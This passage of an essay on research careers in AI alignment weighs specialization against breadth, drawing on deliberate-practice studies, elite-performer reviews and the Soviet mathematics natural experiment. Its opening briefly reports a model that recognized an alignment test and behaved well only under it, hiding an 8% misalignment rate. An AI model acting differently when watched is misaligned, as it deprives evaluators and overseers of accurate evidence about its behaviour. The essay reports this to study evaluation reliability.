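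Evaluations also produce results quickly, but a model that recognizes a test can distort those results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour, and a team that took this score at face value would have concluded that its training had worked. But the test had changed the behaviour it was meant to measure, much as good mentors improved the performance of the manager's new hires. Brooker (2019) notes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* that in computer security an attacker is trying to make the environment wicked. A model that behaves well to pass a test has much the same effect, whatever its motives.

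More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, which gets worse as models get better at recognizing tests. A researcher who learned to trust clean results from older models could be badly wrong about newer ones. The 8% rate that appeared when Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations may not be the true rate either. The DeepMind team says it is hard to verify that a change like this has removed the effect of being tested without causing new behaviour.

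Theorists who study AI systems that don't exist yet can become excellent judges of proofs while getting hardly any practice at judging assumptions. They get good feedback on their proofs, which other mathematicians can usually check. A theorem also doesn't go out of date, because it applies to any future system that meets its conditions. But it may be years before anyone knows whether real systems will meet those conditions.

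In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones. One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, and asked readers to imagine them considering only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more modest steps. The first commenter is right that usefulness is hard to foresee, but Newton could check his theory against the motion of the planets, and Darwin could check his against living species and fossils. Theory about future AI systems often lacks this kind of feedback on whether its ideas are true.

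### Research taste and its feedback loops

Research taste is judgment about which questions, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. In *My Research Process* (2025), Neel Nanda treats it as a set of skills that people mostly learn. He compares learning them to training a neural network, which needs many examples with answers. In research, some answers come within minutes, while others take months or years.

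Over two years, the graduate might design 300 small experiments but choose only four projects, so she would have far more chances to learn how to design experiments than how to choose projects. This is why Nanda has newcomers start with the skills that give quick feedback.

She can also learn more from each decision that is slow to show results. Nanda suggests writing down predictions, reviewing them when the results arrive, and guessing what a mentor will say before asking. He warns that people generally become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are any good.

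Nanda's ordering depends mainly on how quickly feedback comes, but quick feedback can be wrong. A beginner's probe may get a high score in minutes by detecting an accidental feature of the dataset, like the question marks in the DeepMind team's harmless prompts. So beginners need to learn early how to check their feedback by looking at the data and testing on examples from other sources.

A mentor's advice comes quickly, but it has the same limitation, because the mentor developed their taste in the same field, from the same slow and sometimes misleading feedback. A beginner who learned to predict a leading interpretability researcher's answers in early 2024 could easily have learned to expect too much from SAEs. Learning from another field's experts doesn't easily solve this problem, because Nanda finds that research taste often transfers poorly between fields.

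### Citations before answers

With so little feedback on their choice of problem, researchers may judge that choice by citations. But a paper's citations depend partly on how many people enter its area afterwards. Suppose that 20 papers on a new method come out in one year, and every paper on it in the following year cites five of them. The early papers average five citations each if 20 papers follow and 25 if 100 follow, even though the early papers are the same and nobody yet knows whether the method is useful.

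Interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, amid "enormous hype", according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. Wiblin reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is probably dead. Researchers could have built up years of citations for work towards that vision before learning this. Although SAE research was growing quickly, the DeepMind team says that in the first six months after Anthropic's October 2023 results it learned little about whether SAEs could fulfil their original promise.

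Popularity does attract people who test a method. Two serious tests of SAEs appeared within about a year and a half of those first results, while an obscure method might have gone untested for a decade. Citations also help the graduate get a job, whether or not her method works. But she shouldn't treat them as evidence that it works, at least until somebody has compared it with simpler alternatives on a task that matters.

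### Does poor feedback call for breadth?

Epstein argues for breadth because he thinks varied experience helps people in wicked environments. Hogarth and colleagues instead conclude from the same theory that people should try to make their environments kinder. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, participants watched the simulated results of a chance process one after another. With this better information, but no wider range of skills, they gave quite accurate answers to questions about probability that people usually get wrong.

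If the graduate spends six months on each of four ways to make a model safer, and judges all four with tests that the model recognizes, she will end up with four misleading results instead of one. If she switches faster than that, she may not even get results. Nanda warns elsewhere in *My Research Process* that people who switch all the time without exploring anything properly will learn nothing.

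Breadth helps when different methods go wrong in different ways. If three measurements each have a typical systematic error of 15 points, and the errors are unrelated, the average of the three is typically off by about 9 points. If they all share the same error, the average is still off by 15. Ten more tests of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour might well have shared the first test's flaw, whereas work on its activations provided a different kind of evidence. One person doesn't have to master every method to get this benefit, because several specialists can check the same result.

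Another objection is that many people who call a field wicked mean that it is ill-structured. In an ill-structured field, a concept takes very different forms from one case to the next, as "competitive advantage" does in business. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that a field's structure is separate from the quality of its feedback. Emergency doctors have valid signs of disease to work from, but rarely find out what happened to their patients after treatment. Investing is very ill-structured, but investors can learn more from it by recording their decisions and reviewing them later.

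"Ill-structured" does seem a better description of much alignment work. "Deception" can mean a role, a trained reflex or a plan, and a rule that fits one may not fit the others. When general principles don't work well, Commoncog recommends studying many varied cases and comparing them. That gives the graduate a good reason to seek breadth of cases, which she could get by studying many kinds of deception with the same two or three methods, as a specialist in deception would.

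If feedback is poor, a researcher can often improve it with little effort. Before an experiment, she can write down what result would change her mind. Before a long project, she can run what Klein calls a premortem, in which a team imagines that the project has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why.

She might also replace some judgments with fixed rules. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgment with statistical or mechanical rules. The rules did better in about half, the experts in only eight, and the rest showed no difference. Such a rule needs a measurable outcome and many similar cases, so it may help her decide which experiments to repeat but not which agenda to join. For some questions about future models, even the best available proxy tasks are very limited. In those cases, the DeepMind team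 usually advises waiting until models are capable enough to study, which is difficult for someone with two years of funding.

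## Whether early specialization helps or hurts

A researcher who tries several methods before choosing one will have practised it less than someone who chose it immediately. Whether she can catch up depends on how much practice contributes to skill and whether top performers usually specialized early.

### Practice and skill

The best-known case for an early start comes from a 1993 study of violin students in West Berlin by K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. They compared ten students who might become international soloists with ten good students and ten less accomplished ones, most of them likely to become music teachers. Each student estimated their weekly hours of solo practice at each age. The better the group, the more practice its members reported.

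Ericsson used "deliberate practice" to mean activities designed specifically to improve performance, as opposed to playing for pleasure or for an audience. He and his colleagues thought differences in deliberate practice largely explained differences in skill, even among experts. They also thought a late starter couldn't catch up with the best as long as the best kept practising as hard as they could. Malcolm Gladwell later popularized the idea as the rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours.

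Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study in Cleveland. Their interviewers didn't know which group a student belonged to, a precaution that the original study doesn't mention. These are the average hours of solo practice by age 18:

| Group | Berlin (10 per group) | Cleveland (13 per group) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
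| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the best students had practised less than the good ones, although with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. One of the best had practised less than 4,000 hours. But the good students had practised about twice as much as the less accomplished ones.

Larger reviews also found that practice matters less than Ericsson thought. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) describe their earlier analysis of 88 studies, which found that deliberate practice explained 14% of the variance in performance. Roughly speaking, if everyone had practised equally, the spread of performance (its standard deviation) would have shrunk by only 7%. Practice explained 24% of the variance in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. Among elite athletes, it also explained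 1%.

Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies for not meeting his criteria, often because no teacher had supervised the practice. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, he and Harwell accepted 14 of them and put the share at 61%. Much of the gap comes from a correction for people's imperfect memory of how much they practised, which makes practice look less important than it is. The correction is:

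corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)

The observed correlation between practice and performance was 0.54. Correcting it for reliabilities of 0.6 for practice estimates and 0.8 for performance measures raises it to 0.78, which means practice explains 61% of the variance in performance. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier put the reliability of practice estimates at 0.7 or more. If it is 0.8, the share of variance explained falls to 46%. But *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed* notes in Ericsson's defence that Macnamara and Hambrick also co-wrote a study in which variables related to practice explained over half the variance in peak chess ratings.

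Practice can be essential for everyone and still explain little of the differences in skill between people, because some people need much less of it than others. In a study of a Buenos Aires chess club, players' estimates of the practice they had needed to reach master level ranged from 3,016 to 23,608 hours.

The kind of practice matters too. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that activities close to deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient for learning as playing games, though players spent more than 90% of their time on games. For an alignment researcher, running projects is probably the equivalent of playing games. She could add exercises with known answers, such as predicting a published result before reading it. These would help her design experiments, but few such exercises exist for choosing a research question.

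These figures cover how much people practise and how, but they don't show that a person has to practise only one thing from the start.

### The early years of top performers

The strongest recent evidence against early specialization comes from Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review in *Science*. It covers 19 datasets and 34,839 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, chess players and composers. Macnamara and Hambrick are two of its four authors, so it isn't independent of the earlier case against Ericsson.

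Their main finding is that nearly 90% of early and adult stars were stars at only one of those stages. In sport, 18% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors later did so as adults, and 28% of adult internationals had done so as juniors. Out of 100 junior internationals, 18 would also compete internationally as adults. If those 18 are 28% of all adult internationals, there are about 64 adult internationals. That makes 146 different people, of whom 18, or about 12%, belong to both groups. The overlap was similarly small between the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults.

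Güllich and colleagues then compared the very best adults with those just below them. The best had usually spent more time on other disciplines and progressed more slowly at first. The gap between the two groups' average practice in other disciplines, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), was 0.58 in science, 0.51 in athletics and 0.39 in music. If breadth follows a bell curve in both groups, a d of 0.58 means that a randomly chosen scientist from the top group would have a broader background than one from the group just below about 66% of the time. For slower early progress, d ranged from 0.41 to 0.56.

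The science results rest mainly on three comparisons:

| Top group | Comparison group | How the top group differed |
|---|---|---|
| 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry | 1,595 nominees who hadn't won | Lower citation ranking early in the 28 years before the award or nomination |
| 45 German Nobel laureates in the sciences | 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award | Fewer student scholarships, a later first professorship, more work in other disciplines and professions |
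| 510 Nobel laureates in the sciences | 2,900 members of the Royal Society or the US National Academy of Sciences | More pursuits outside science |

"Early" means something different here than it does for child athletes. The first comparison covers adults' working lives, since a laureate who won at 60 would enter it at 32. But the breadth in the other two comparisons includes music, art and crafts as well as other sciences, and painting at weekends isn't much like dividing a working week between linear probes and SAEs. The laureates' hobbies may also be better recorded, because people write more about Nobel laureates' lives than about those of other academy members.

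The evidence from other fields is uneven. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, an opera tended to be more successful if its composer had already written more music of all kinds, but less successful if the composer had already written many operas of the same type. In chess, players ranked in the world's top three over ten years had been 62 rating points weaker at age 14 than those ranked fourth to tenth. With a 62-point gap, the stronger player scores about 59% on average. But the comparison covers only 24 players, and those who were weaker at 14 could still have been strong for their age. The review cites Viswanathan Anand as a player who looked less remarkable in his youth. A reader of The Common Reader objected that he was India's adult champion at 16 and a grandmaster at 18.

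Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations for why early breadth might help:

- *Search and match.* People who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits them.
- *Enhanced learning capital.* Varied experience makes people better learners, because they meet more kinds of problem and find out which ways of learning work for them.
- *Limited risks.* People who don't commit everything to one discipline early are less likely to burn out, get injured or end up stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

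They offer these as hypotheses for others to test. In Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*, Edson Filho, a performance psychology researcher at Boston University, noted that the analysis doesn't include factors such as money and coaching. A family that can afford three sports may also be able to afford a better coach.

### What happens when researchers study only the best

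Critics of the review raised a more basic objection, which is that studying only successful people can make two helpful qualities look opposed. Suppose that a person can reach the elite through high early skill or through fast growth later on, and that 1,000 people divide up like this:

| | Fast later growth | Slow later growth |
|---|---|---|
| High early skill | 30 | 70 |
| Low early skill | 70 | 830 |

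1. In the whole group, the two qualities go together. Of the 100 people with high early skill, 30% grow fast later. Of the 900 with low early skill, only about 8% do.
2. The elite consists of everyone with at least one of the two qualities, which is 170 people. The 830 with neither drop out of view.
3. Among the elite, 30% of those with high early skill grew fast later. All 70 of those with low early skill did, because they couldn't have got in otherwise.
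4. Somebody who sees only the elite could easily conclude that early skill holds people back.

If early skill and fast growth were unrelated, a group of 1,000 people might include 10 with both, 90 with only early skill, 90 with only fast growth and 810 with neither. Then 10% of people would grow fast, whether or not they had early skill. But if the elite are those with at least one of the two qualities, 10% of the elite with early skill would grow fast, compared with 100% of the elite without it.

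The researcher Michel Nivard made this argument against the review in a critique quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*. He accepts that early and adult performance are negatively related among the elite, but calls this "the mechanical consequence of selection" and points out that the two are positively related in the population. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, makes the case more generally. Using simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time, it finds that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of something that helps people early on. The results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

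Ericsson and others may have made a related mistake. According to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, they found that cognitive ability wasn't strongly associated with skilled performance and concluded that it plays no role in developing expertise. Critics replied that studies of experts leave out most of the population, and with it much of the variation in ability.

Güllich and colleagues considered whether two statistical artefacts might explain their results. One was restriction of range, which makes associations look smaller when everyone in a sample performs at a similar level. The other was regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. They reply that neither explains a negative link between early and peak performance, or predictors that point in opposite directions for juniors and adults. This is a fair answer to those two worries, but it doesn't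 answer Nivard, because the kind of selection in the table turns a positive link into a negative one.

However, Nivard's argument doesn't apply equally to all of the review. In the table, high early skill is enough to get a person into the elite, but most of the review's comparisons are between adults grouped by what they achieved as adults. Choosing people by adult achievement alone can't change how good Nobel laureates or national prizewinners were in their youth, so it can't create a false difference between them. A false difference could arise only if early success also helped people into the sample in some other way. This could well happen in science, where an early breakthrough might help somebody win a national prize or a Nobel nomination years later. It is less likely with chess ratings, which depend on results.

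So the very best may really have progressed more slowly than the people just below them, but that wouldn't make slow progress a good strategy. Güllich and colleagues themselves report that the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times as high for athletes who had reached junior ones as for everyone else. They explain why this is compatible with their headline finding. If 1,000 out of 100,000 young athletes reach the international junior level, about 180 of them become senior internationals, along with about 440 of the other 99,000. Most senior internationals were therefore never junior internationals, even though junior internationals were about 40 times as likely as other athletes to reach the senior level (18% compared with about 0.4%).

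Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* asks whether the review made this selection error, and remarks that short players seem to do well in the NBA. A short player who gets in must be exceptionally good in other ways, but being short didn't help him get there. Likewise, a late developer who wins a Nobel Prize may have succeeded despite a slow start.

The review is good evidence that people can reach the top after a slow or varied start, which contradicts Ericsson's strongest claim. It is much weaker evidence for its advice that young people should limit practice in their main discipline and add about two others. To test that advice, researchers would have to follow everyone who started, including those who tried several disciplines and succeeded in none of them.

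### Specializing at 22 or 30

Some of the reasons early stars fade in sport don't apply to adults choosing a research method. *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, notes that many top young athletes reached puberty early or were born early in their age group's year. These advantages shrink or reverse by adulthood, and they don't affect a researcher's results with an SAE.

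Even within sport, the best time to specialize varies. *The Association Between Early Sport Specialization and Injury and Career Outcomes*, a study of American football players, cites research in which athletes who specialized earlier did better in elite marathon running and in soccer. *Early sport specialization and youth athlete health* concludes that the evidence does not show a general advantage for early specialization. This does not mean that later is always better. There is no reason to expect alignment research to match the average across sports.

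By the review's standards, the graduate would also be specializing late whatever she did. World-class athletes typically played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. The graduate has a general education, a mathematics degree and useful programming skills. A physicist who moves into alignment at 30 has also spent years in another science. Spending two years on SAEs after that kind of background is closer to a world-class athlete settling on a main sport than to a child giving up all other sports.

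A head start in a method is also short. Researchers have been training sparse autoencoders on language models for little more than three years, so nobody has the eight-year lead that a violinist who began at four has over one who began at twelve. If one person takes up a method two years before another and both work at the same pace, the later starter has a third of the other's experience after her first year and five-sixths after her tenth. The early starter may still gain a lasting advantage, but more from becoming senior while the field is small than from the extra practice.

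The search-and-match explanation applies best to alignment research. The graduate may have learned how to learn during her degree, but she can only find out whether she prefers reading activations or designing evaluations by trying both. She may learn little from a short trial about whether either method works.

Enhanced learning capital is more doubtful because research on transfer has been discouraging. A researcher who has already learned one hard discipline probably gains less general learning ability from a third alignment method than a child gains from a second instrument. As for limited risks, training runs don't cause physical injuries, but researchers do burn out or get stuck in a method that is losing value. To limit these risks, a researcher needs savings, contacts and some skills that other teams want, and she can have all of these while specializing.

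The review's comparison may also be less relevant to her, because it contrasts the best in the world with people who are merely excellent, and most researchers would be happy to be in either group. Güllich and colleagues report that in earlier research on adults below the elite, more practice in a person's own discipline goes with better performance, while practice in other disciplines makes a negligible difference. She also may not have time for the slower route. The German laureates took longer than other prizewinners to get their first professorship, but they did get one, and the graduate will need something to show when her funding ends in two years.

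## Who gains when a field speeds up

Alignment research is moving quickly, which could help either a specialist or a generalist. A specialist has less to read, so she can absorb new results in her area sooner than a generalist can. But a generalist has less to lose if those results make one method obsolete. Testing which advantage matters more is usually hard, because able researchers are drawn to fast-moving areas and also make them move faster. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) avoided this problem in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* by studying mathematicians outside the Soviet Union. When the Soviet system collapsed, some areas of mathematics suddenly sped up for reasons unrelated to these mathematicians.

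### A flood of Soviet results

Borjas and Doran (2012) describe the background in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. In 1936, a political campaign accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his main results for foreign journals, among other things. He survived, but Soviet mathematicians then began publishing almost entirely in Russian and in Soviet journals. Officials also restricted travel and opened letters from abroad.

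Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialize in different areas. In the late 1980s, for every American paper in the same field, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations but only 0.06 on statistics. Much of this was an accident of history. Andrey Kolmogorov, for example, attracted brilliant students to probability and related subjects for four decades.

Contact between Soviet and American mathematicians opened up around 1990. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might help. A Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Soviet work had been especially strong in integral equations and Fourier analysis, so those areas sped up most, while areas such as commutative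 rings were hardly affected. Mathematicians hadn't chosen their specialisms with this in mind, since almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

### Who counts as a specialist

Teodoridis and colleagues sorted each mathematician's papers from the 1980s into 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics. If sᵢ is the share of a person's papers in subfield i, their diversification index is:

1 − √(Σ sᵢ²)

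A mathematician with all her papers in one subfield scores 1 − √1 = 0. If she has half in each of two, the squared shares add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and she scores 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.29. An even spread over all 33 subfields would score 0.83, but nobody in the study scored above 0.53. The researchers defined specialists as people who scored 0 and generalists as the top tenth, who scored above 0.29. They left out everyone in between, and anyone with fewer than four papers before the collapse.

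Suppose an alignment researcher has written ten papers: six on SAEs, two on linear probes and two on evaluations. The squared shares of her papers on each topic add up to 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.44, so she scores 0.34 and counts as a generalist. A T-shaped researcher with eight papers on SAEs and one on each of the other topics scores 0.19, which would exclude her from the main analysis. The results held when the whole range of scores was used, but this doesn't show whether people in the middle did better than those at both extremes.

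The scores also depend on how broadly each area is defined. The study used broad mathematical subfields, such as partial differential equations and algebraic geometry. If probes and SAEs both count as interpretability, the first alignment researcher scores only 0.18 and is no longer a generalist. Someone who had used five methods, all within interpretability, would score 0 and count as a specialist. So if specialists did well in this study, that is a better argument for staying in interpretability than for staying with SAEs.

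### What happened after the collapse

The researchers defined "faster" areas by ranking mathematicians according to how much of their work was in subfields where Soviet work had been strong, and taking the top tenth. They then made a three-way comparison:

1. They measured how each person's output changed after 1989, which removes lasting differences in talent.
2. In slower areas, they compared the change for specialists with the change for generalists.
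3. They did the same in faster areas, and compared the two gaps. Anything that affected specialists everywhere would appear in both gaps and cancel out.

They counted each paper as one, plus one for every citation it had received by 2014. The table shows the results, with the change for generalists in slower areas set at 100:

| | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Slower areas | 78 | 100 |
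| Faster areas | 90 | 63 |

In slower areas, specialists produced about 22% less than generalists (78 compared with 100). In faster areas, they produced over 40% more (90 compared with 63). Dividing the second ratio (about 1.43) by the first (0.78) gives about 1.83, which is the source of the study's best-known figure, a relative gain of 83% for specialists. INSEAD Knowledge's *Creating, Fast and Slow*, a popular summary by one of the researchers, misleadingly reports that specialists published 83% more papers than generalists. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 23% to 174%.

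Generalists in faster areas produced 37% less than generalists in slower areas, while specialists in faster areas produced 16% more than specialists in slower areas.

A mathematician who couldn't predict which areas would speed up might still have preferred to be a generalist. If p is the chance of being in a faster area, a specialist can expect 78 + 12p and a generalist 100 − 37p. Specializing is therefore better only if the area has more than about a 45% chance of speeding up this much. Most areas of alignment are moving fast, so the chance there could well be higher, but specialists also have to be able to use the new results.

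The main finding held up in several checks. Generalists had started with a better record, averaging about 62 on the citation-weighted measure in the 1980s compared with 45 for specialists. The researchers therefore matched 2,038 specialists with 2,038 generalists who had similar records, and the relative gain for specialists was slightly larger in this matched sample. Specialists hadn't begun to gain on generalists before 1989, and the pattern was similar for the 5% most cited papers.

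Soviet mathematicians also emigrated, so generalists might have suffered from competition for jobs rather than from the pace of research. To test this, the researchers looked at authors in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, and found the same pattern. Borjas and Doran did find seven émigrés there, too few to make much difference among more than 4,800 mathematicians.

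### Keeping up

Teodoridis and colleagues think that specialists in a slow-moving area gradually run out of promising ways to combine the ideas they know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. When new results arrive quickly, specialists have plenty of fresh material in their own area, and they know that area well enough to see which gaps the new results could fill.

Generalists may have too much to read. Suppose a researcher can absorb ten important results a year, and each of five areas produces two. A generalist can keep up with all five. If one area starts to produce ten a year, a specialist in that area can still absorb them all, but the generalist faces 18 results and misses eight. If all five areas speed up that much, she faces 50 and misses 40. Only some areas of mathematics sped up in 1989, so a generalist in alignment may be in a worse position than the mathematicians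 were, unless she only needs to know roughly what each result is good for.

Specialists' number of collaborators also rose by about 37% relative to generalists' in faster areas, but fell by about 10% in slower ones. Generalists in faster areas worked with about as many specialists as generalists in slower areas did, but with fewer other generalists. People in a fast-moving area may look for partners who know it deeply. But successful researchers also attract collaborators, so the specialists' success could explain part of the increase.

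The advantage may come from experience rather than narrowness. The diversification index measures the share of a researcher's papers in each subfield, so a mathematician with four papers, all in one subfield, gets the same score as one with 40. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* covers nearly a million biomedical papers and reports that citations were more strongly associated with the amount of work a team had done on a topic than with the share of its work on that topic. A researcher with ten years' experience can add a second area without losing what she knows about the first. The graduate has only two years, so every month she spends on evaluations leaves a month less for SAEs.

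The mathematicians were also established in their areas before the new results arrived. If the graduate specializes in an area that is already moving fast, she will start behind the people who were there before her.

### When the new ideas bring new competitors

Borjas and Doran found that the same event harmed many American mathematicians. They estimate that an American whose earlier work perfectly matched the Soviet mix of fields published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated to it. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that period. Some of those affected moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing.

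This finding may not contradict the 16% gain for specialists in faster areas, because the studies cover different people. Borjas and Doran include nearly 30,000 American mathematicians, many with only one or two papers, and don't compare specialists with generalists. The US received 336 émigrés, who were much more productive than the average American mathematician. Across countries, the losses were larger where more émigrés arrived and where mathematicians competed more for space in international journals. Japan had no clear loss.

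A specialist can therefore do better than a generalist in a fast-moving area and still fall behind the people who sped it up. Those people weren't necessarily narrow specialists. The émigrés to the US had published in a median of 5.5 fields, compared with two for Americans, though they had also written more papers and so had more chances to enter new fields.

In 1991, 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed, and the American Mathematical Society named highly qualified recent immigrants as a leading cause. Alignment speeds up partly because more people join it, so a graduate entering the field could face the same problem. Alignment specialists should suffer less if the number of jobs grows as fast as the number of good applicants.

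### Change that adds and change that replaces

Borjas and Doran point out that in mathematics, a correct proof stays correct. A Western expert on integral equations could use Soviet theorems along with what she already knew. Even old results became more useful, and the share of American citations going to Soviet papers from before 1990 rose about 40% above its earlier trend. A new alignment method may instead do the same job as an old one, leaving the expert in the old method with less to offer.

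Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson made this distinction for companies in *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), which studied the cement, airline and minicomputer industries. They called a change "competence-enhancing" if it builds on what existing firms can do, and "competence-destroying" if it requires new skills and knowledge. The Open University quotes their view that when a change builds on existing skills, "the rich are likely to get richer". When it doesn't, established firms are often too slow to adapt, and new firms enter the industry.

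Teodoridis and colleagues accept that their result may not hold for changes of the second kind. Einstein's physics, for example, challenged many assumptions that Newtonian physicists relied on. They write that after a revolution like that, specialists may no longer have an advantage over generalists.

Alignment has had both sorts of change, often at the same time. Exactly who gained and who lost is a matter of judgment, but a reasonable attempt looks like this:

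| Change | Added to the skills of | Replaced some skills of |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | People who knew how to collect good preference data | People who trained separate reward models |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Reinforcement learning researchers | People who collected human judgments of maths and code |
| Transcoders and crosscoders | SAE researchers | Hardly anyone |
| Tests in which linear probes beat SAEs | People who knew probes and experimental design | People who built detectors from SAE features |
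| Models that reason at length in writing | People who built monitors for text | People who used activations to answer questions that the text now answers |
| Models that recognize tests | Researchers who could change a model's activations | Evaluators who relied on simple tests of behaviour |

The same change can add to one specialist's skills and replace another's, depending on what each specialized in. Someone who could only build detectors from SAE features gained little from most of these changes. A researcher who knew interpretability more broadly could use the new kinds of SAE, go back to linear probes for detection, and help evaluators whose tests had stopped working. The study's result probably applies better to this researcher than to the SAE specialist, because the mathematical subfields were also broad.

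Which plan is better could therefore depend on how often change replaces skills. Suppose a specialist in a fast area produces 90, as the mathematicians did, when change adds to her skills, but only 40 (an invented figure) when it replaces them. If generalists produce 63 either way, specialists do better on average as long as fewer than about 54% of changes replace skills. Nobody has measured how much alignment specialists lose when change replaces their skills, or how common such changes are in the field.

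### Evidence from other fields

Breadth seems to help when a new tool comes from outside a field. In *Jack of all trades and master of knowledge*, Nagle and Teodoridis (2020) studied Microsoft's Kinect, an Xbox motion sensor that researchers unexpectedly adopted, by comparing researchers of similar ability whose earlier work differed in breadth. Generalists led in discovering new uses for the Kinect, according to Fortune's *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (2021). Roboticists used it in robots that could navigate complex landscapes, and archaeologists used it to let people explore historical sites in 3D.

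Teodoridis worked on both this study and the one on mathematicians, and the findings are compatible. Western specialists in integral equations could build on Soviet work because they already knew the subject, while the Kinect let researchers with no experience of motion sensing enter the field. A generalist in alignment might have the same advantage if the next important method comes from computer security or neuroscience, but a specialist would probably be quicker to use a better SAE.

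Specialists may also find it harder to adapt later in their careers. Bisset (2026), in *Specialisation and the Career Outcomes of Inventors*, followed highly prolific inventors and found that the more specialized ones were less likely to contribute to a top-cited invention over the rest of their careers. Bisset calls the evidence suggestive and thinks it is consistent with specialists' knowledge going out of date. Counting top-cited inventions may miss a lot of useful work, though, and a late-career decline shouldn't worry the graduate much, since she is planning for two years.

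*The Longevity of Innovation* found that the reference specialists cited most was more likely to come from early in their career, while generalists more often relied on work they had come across later. This could mean specialists are slow to give up what they learned in training, but someone who stays in one field may also have good reasons to keep citing its most important paper.

The same study found that papers drawing on more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive, even though generalists produced more disruptive work overall. Its explanation is that generalists benefit from moving into new areas and learning them afresh, rather than from combining many areas in one paper. An earlier study, discussed in *Specialisation and experience of research teams*, similarly found that the computer scientists with the most impact worked on diverse topics over their careers but concentrated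 on one or two fields at a time.

This would let the graduate benefit from depth while new results add to her skills, and leave when those results start to replace her skills. Whether she leaves in time may depend partly on who she works with. In high-energy physics, *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that scientists whose collaborators had more diverse expertise changed their research interests more, while those with larger networks tended to change less. These are correlations, and people who want to change topic may seek out collaborators with different expertise. Still, an SAE specialist who works only with other SAE specialists will have fewer people to tell her that other methods are overtaking SAEs, or to help her learn the next one.

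## What it costs to change research area

A specialist who can leave a fading area with little harm to her career gets most of the benefits of depth with much less of the risk. If leaving would set her back a lot, she has to choose her first area more carefully. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues compared millions of papers with their authors' earlier work. The further a paper was from that work, the less impact it tended to have, a loss they call the pivot penalty.

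### How far is a move?

Hill and colleagues measured distance by what researchers cite. For each paper, they counted how often it cited each journal, then compared these counts with the ones for the author's papers from the previous three years. If u is the list of counts for the new paper and v is the list for the earlier ones, then:

pivot size = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The fraction is called the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if the lists have no journals in common. Suppose a researcher's recent papers cited journal A 40 times and journal B 30 times. A new paper that cites only A has a similarity of 40/50 = 0.8, so its pivot size is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The pivot size is 0.4 for a paper that cites only B and 1 for a paper that cites only journal C.

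Three researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate these numbers. Nobody seems to have calculated pivot sizes for alignment researchers, so the last column is only a guess at similar moves for an SAE specialist.

| Pivot size | Earlier work | Paper in 2020 | Similar move from SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | A related coronavirus in camels, and bat viruses | Isolating the new coronavirus | Linear probes |
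| 0.51 | Immune responses to HIV and influenza vaccines | A COVID-19 vaccine candidate | Designing evaluations |
| 0.95 | Statistical patterns in urban crime | Forecasting the spread of COVID-19 | AI governance |

The move from HIV to COVID-19 vaccines was quite ordinary in size. Even when researchers stayed in the same broad field, the average pivot size was about 0.5.

The crime researcher may also have needed less new mathematics than a pivot size of 0.95 suggests. One of the earlier papers modelled "self-exciting" processes, in which each event makes more events likely, and infections spread in much the same way. Pivot size reflects changes of subject and readers better than changes of technique.

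### Papers far from home

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Across 25.8 million papers, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots averaged about 30% more citations than the norm, and those with the largest averaged about 55% fewer. Papers with larger pivots did worse in more than nine in ten fields.

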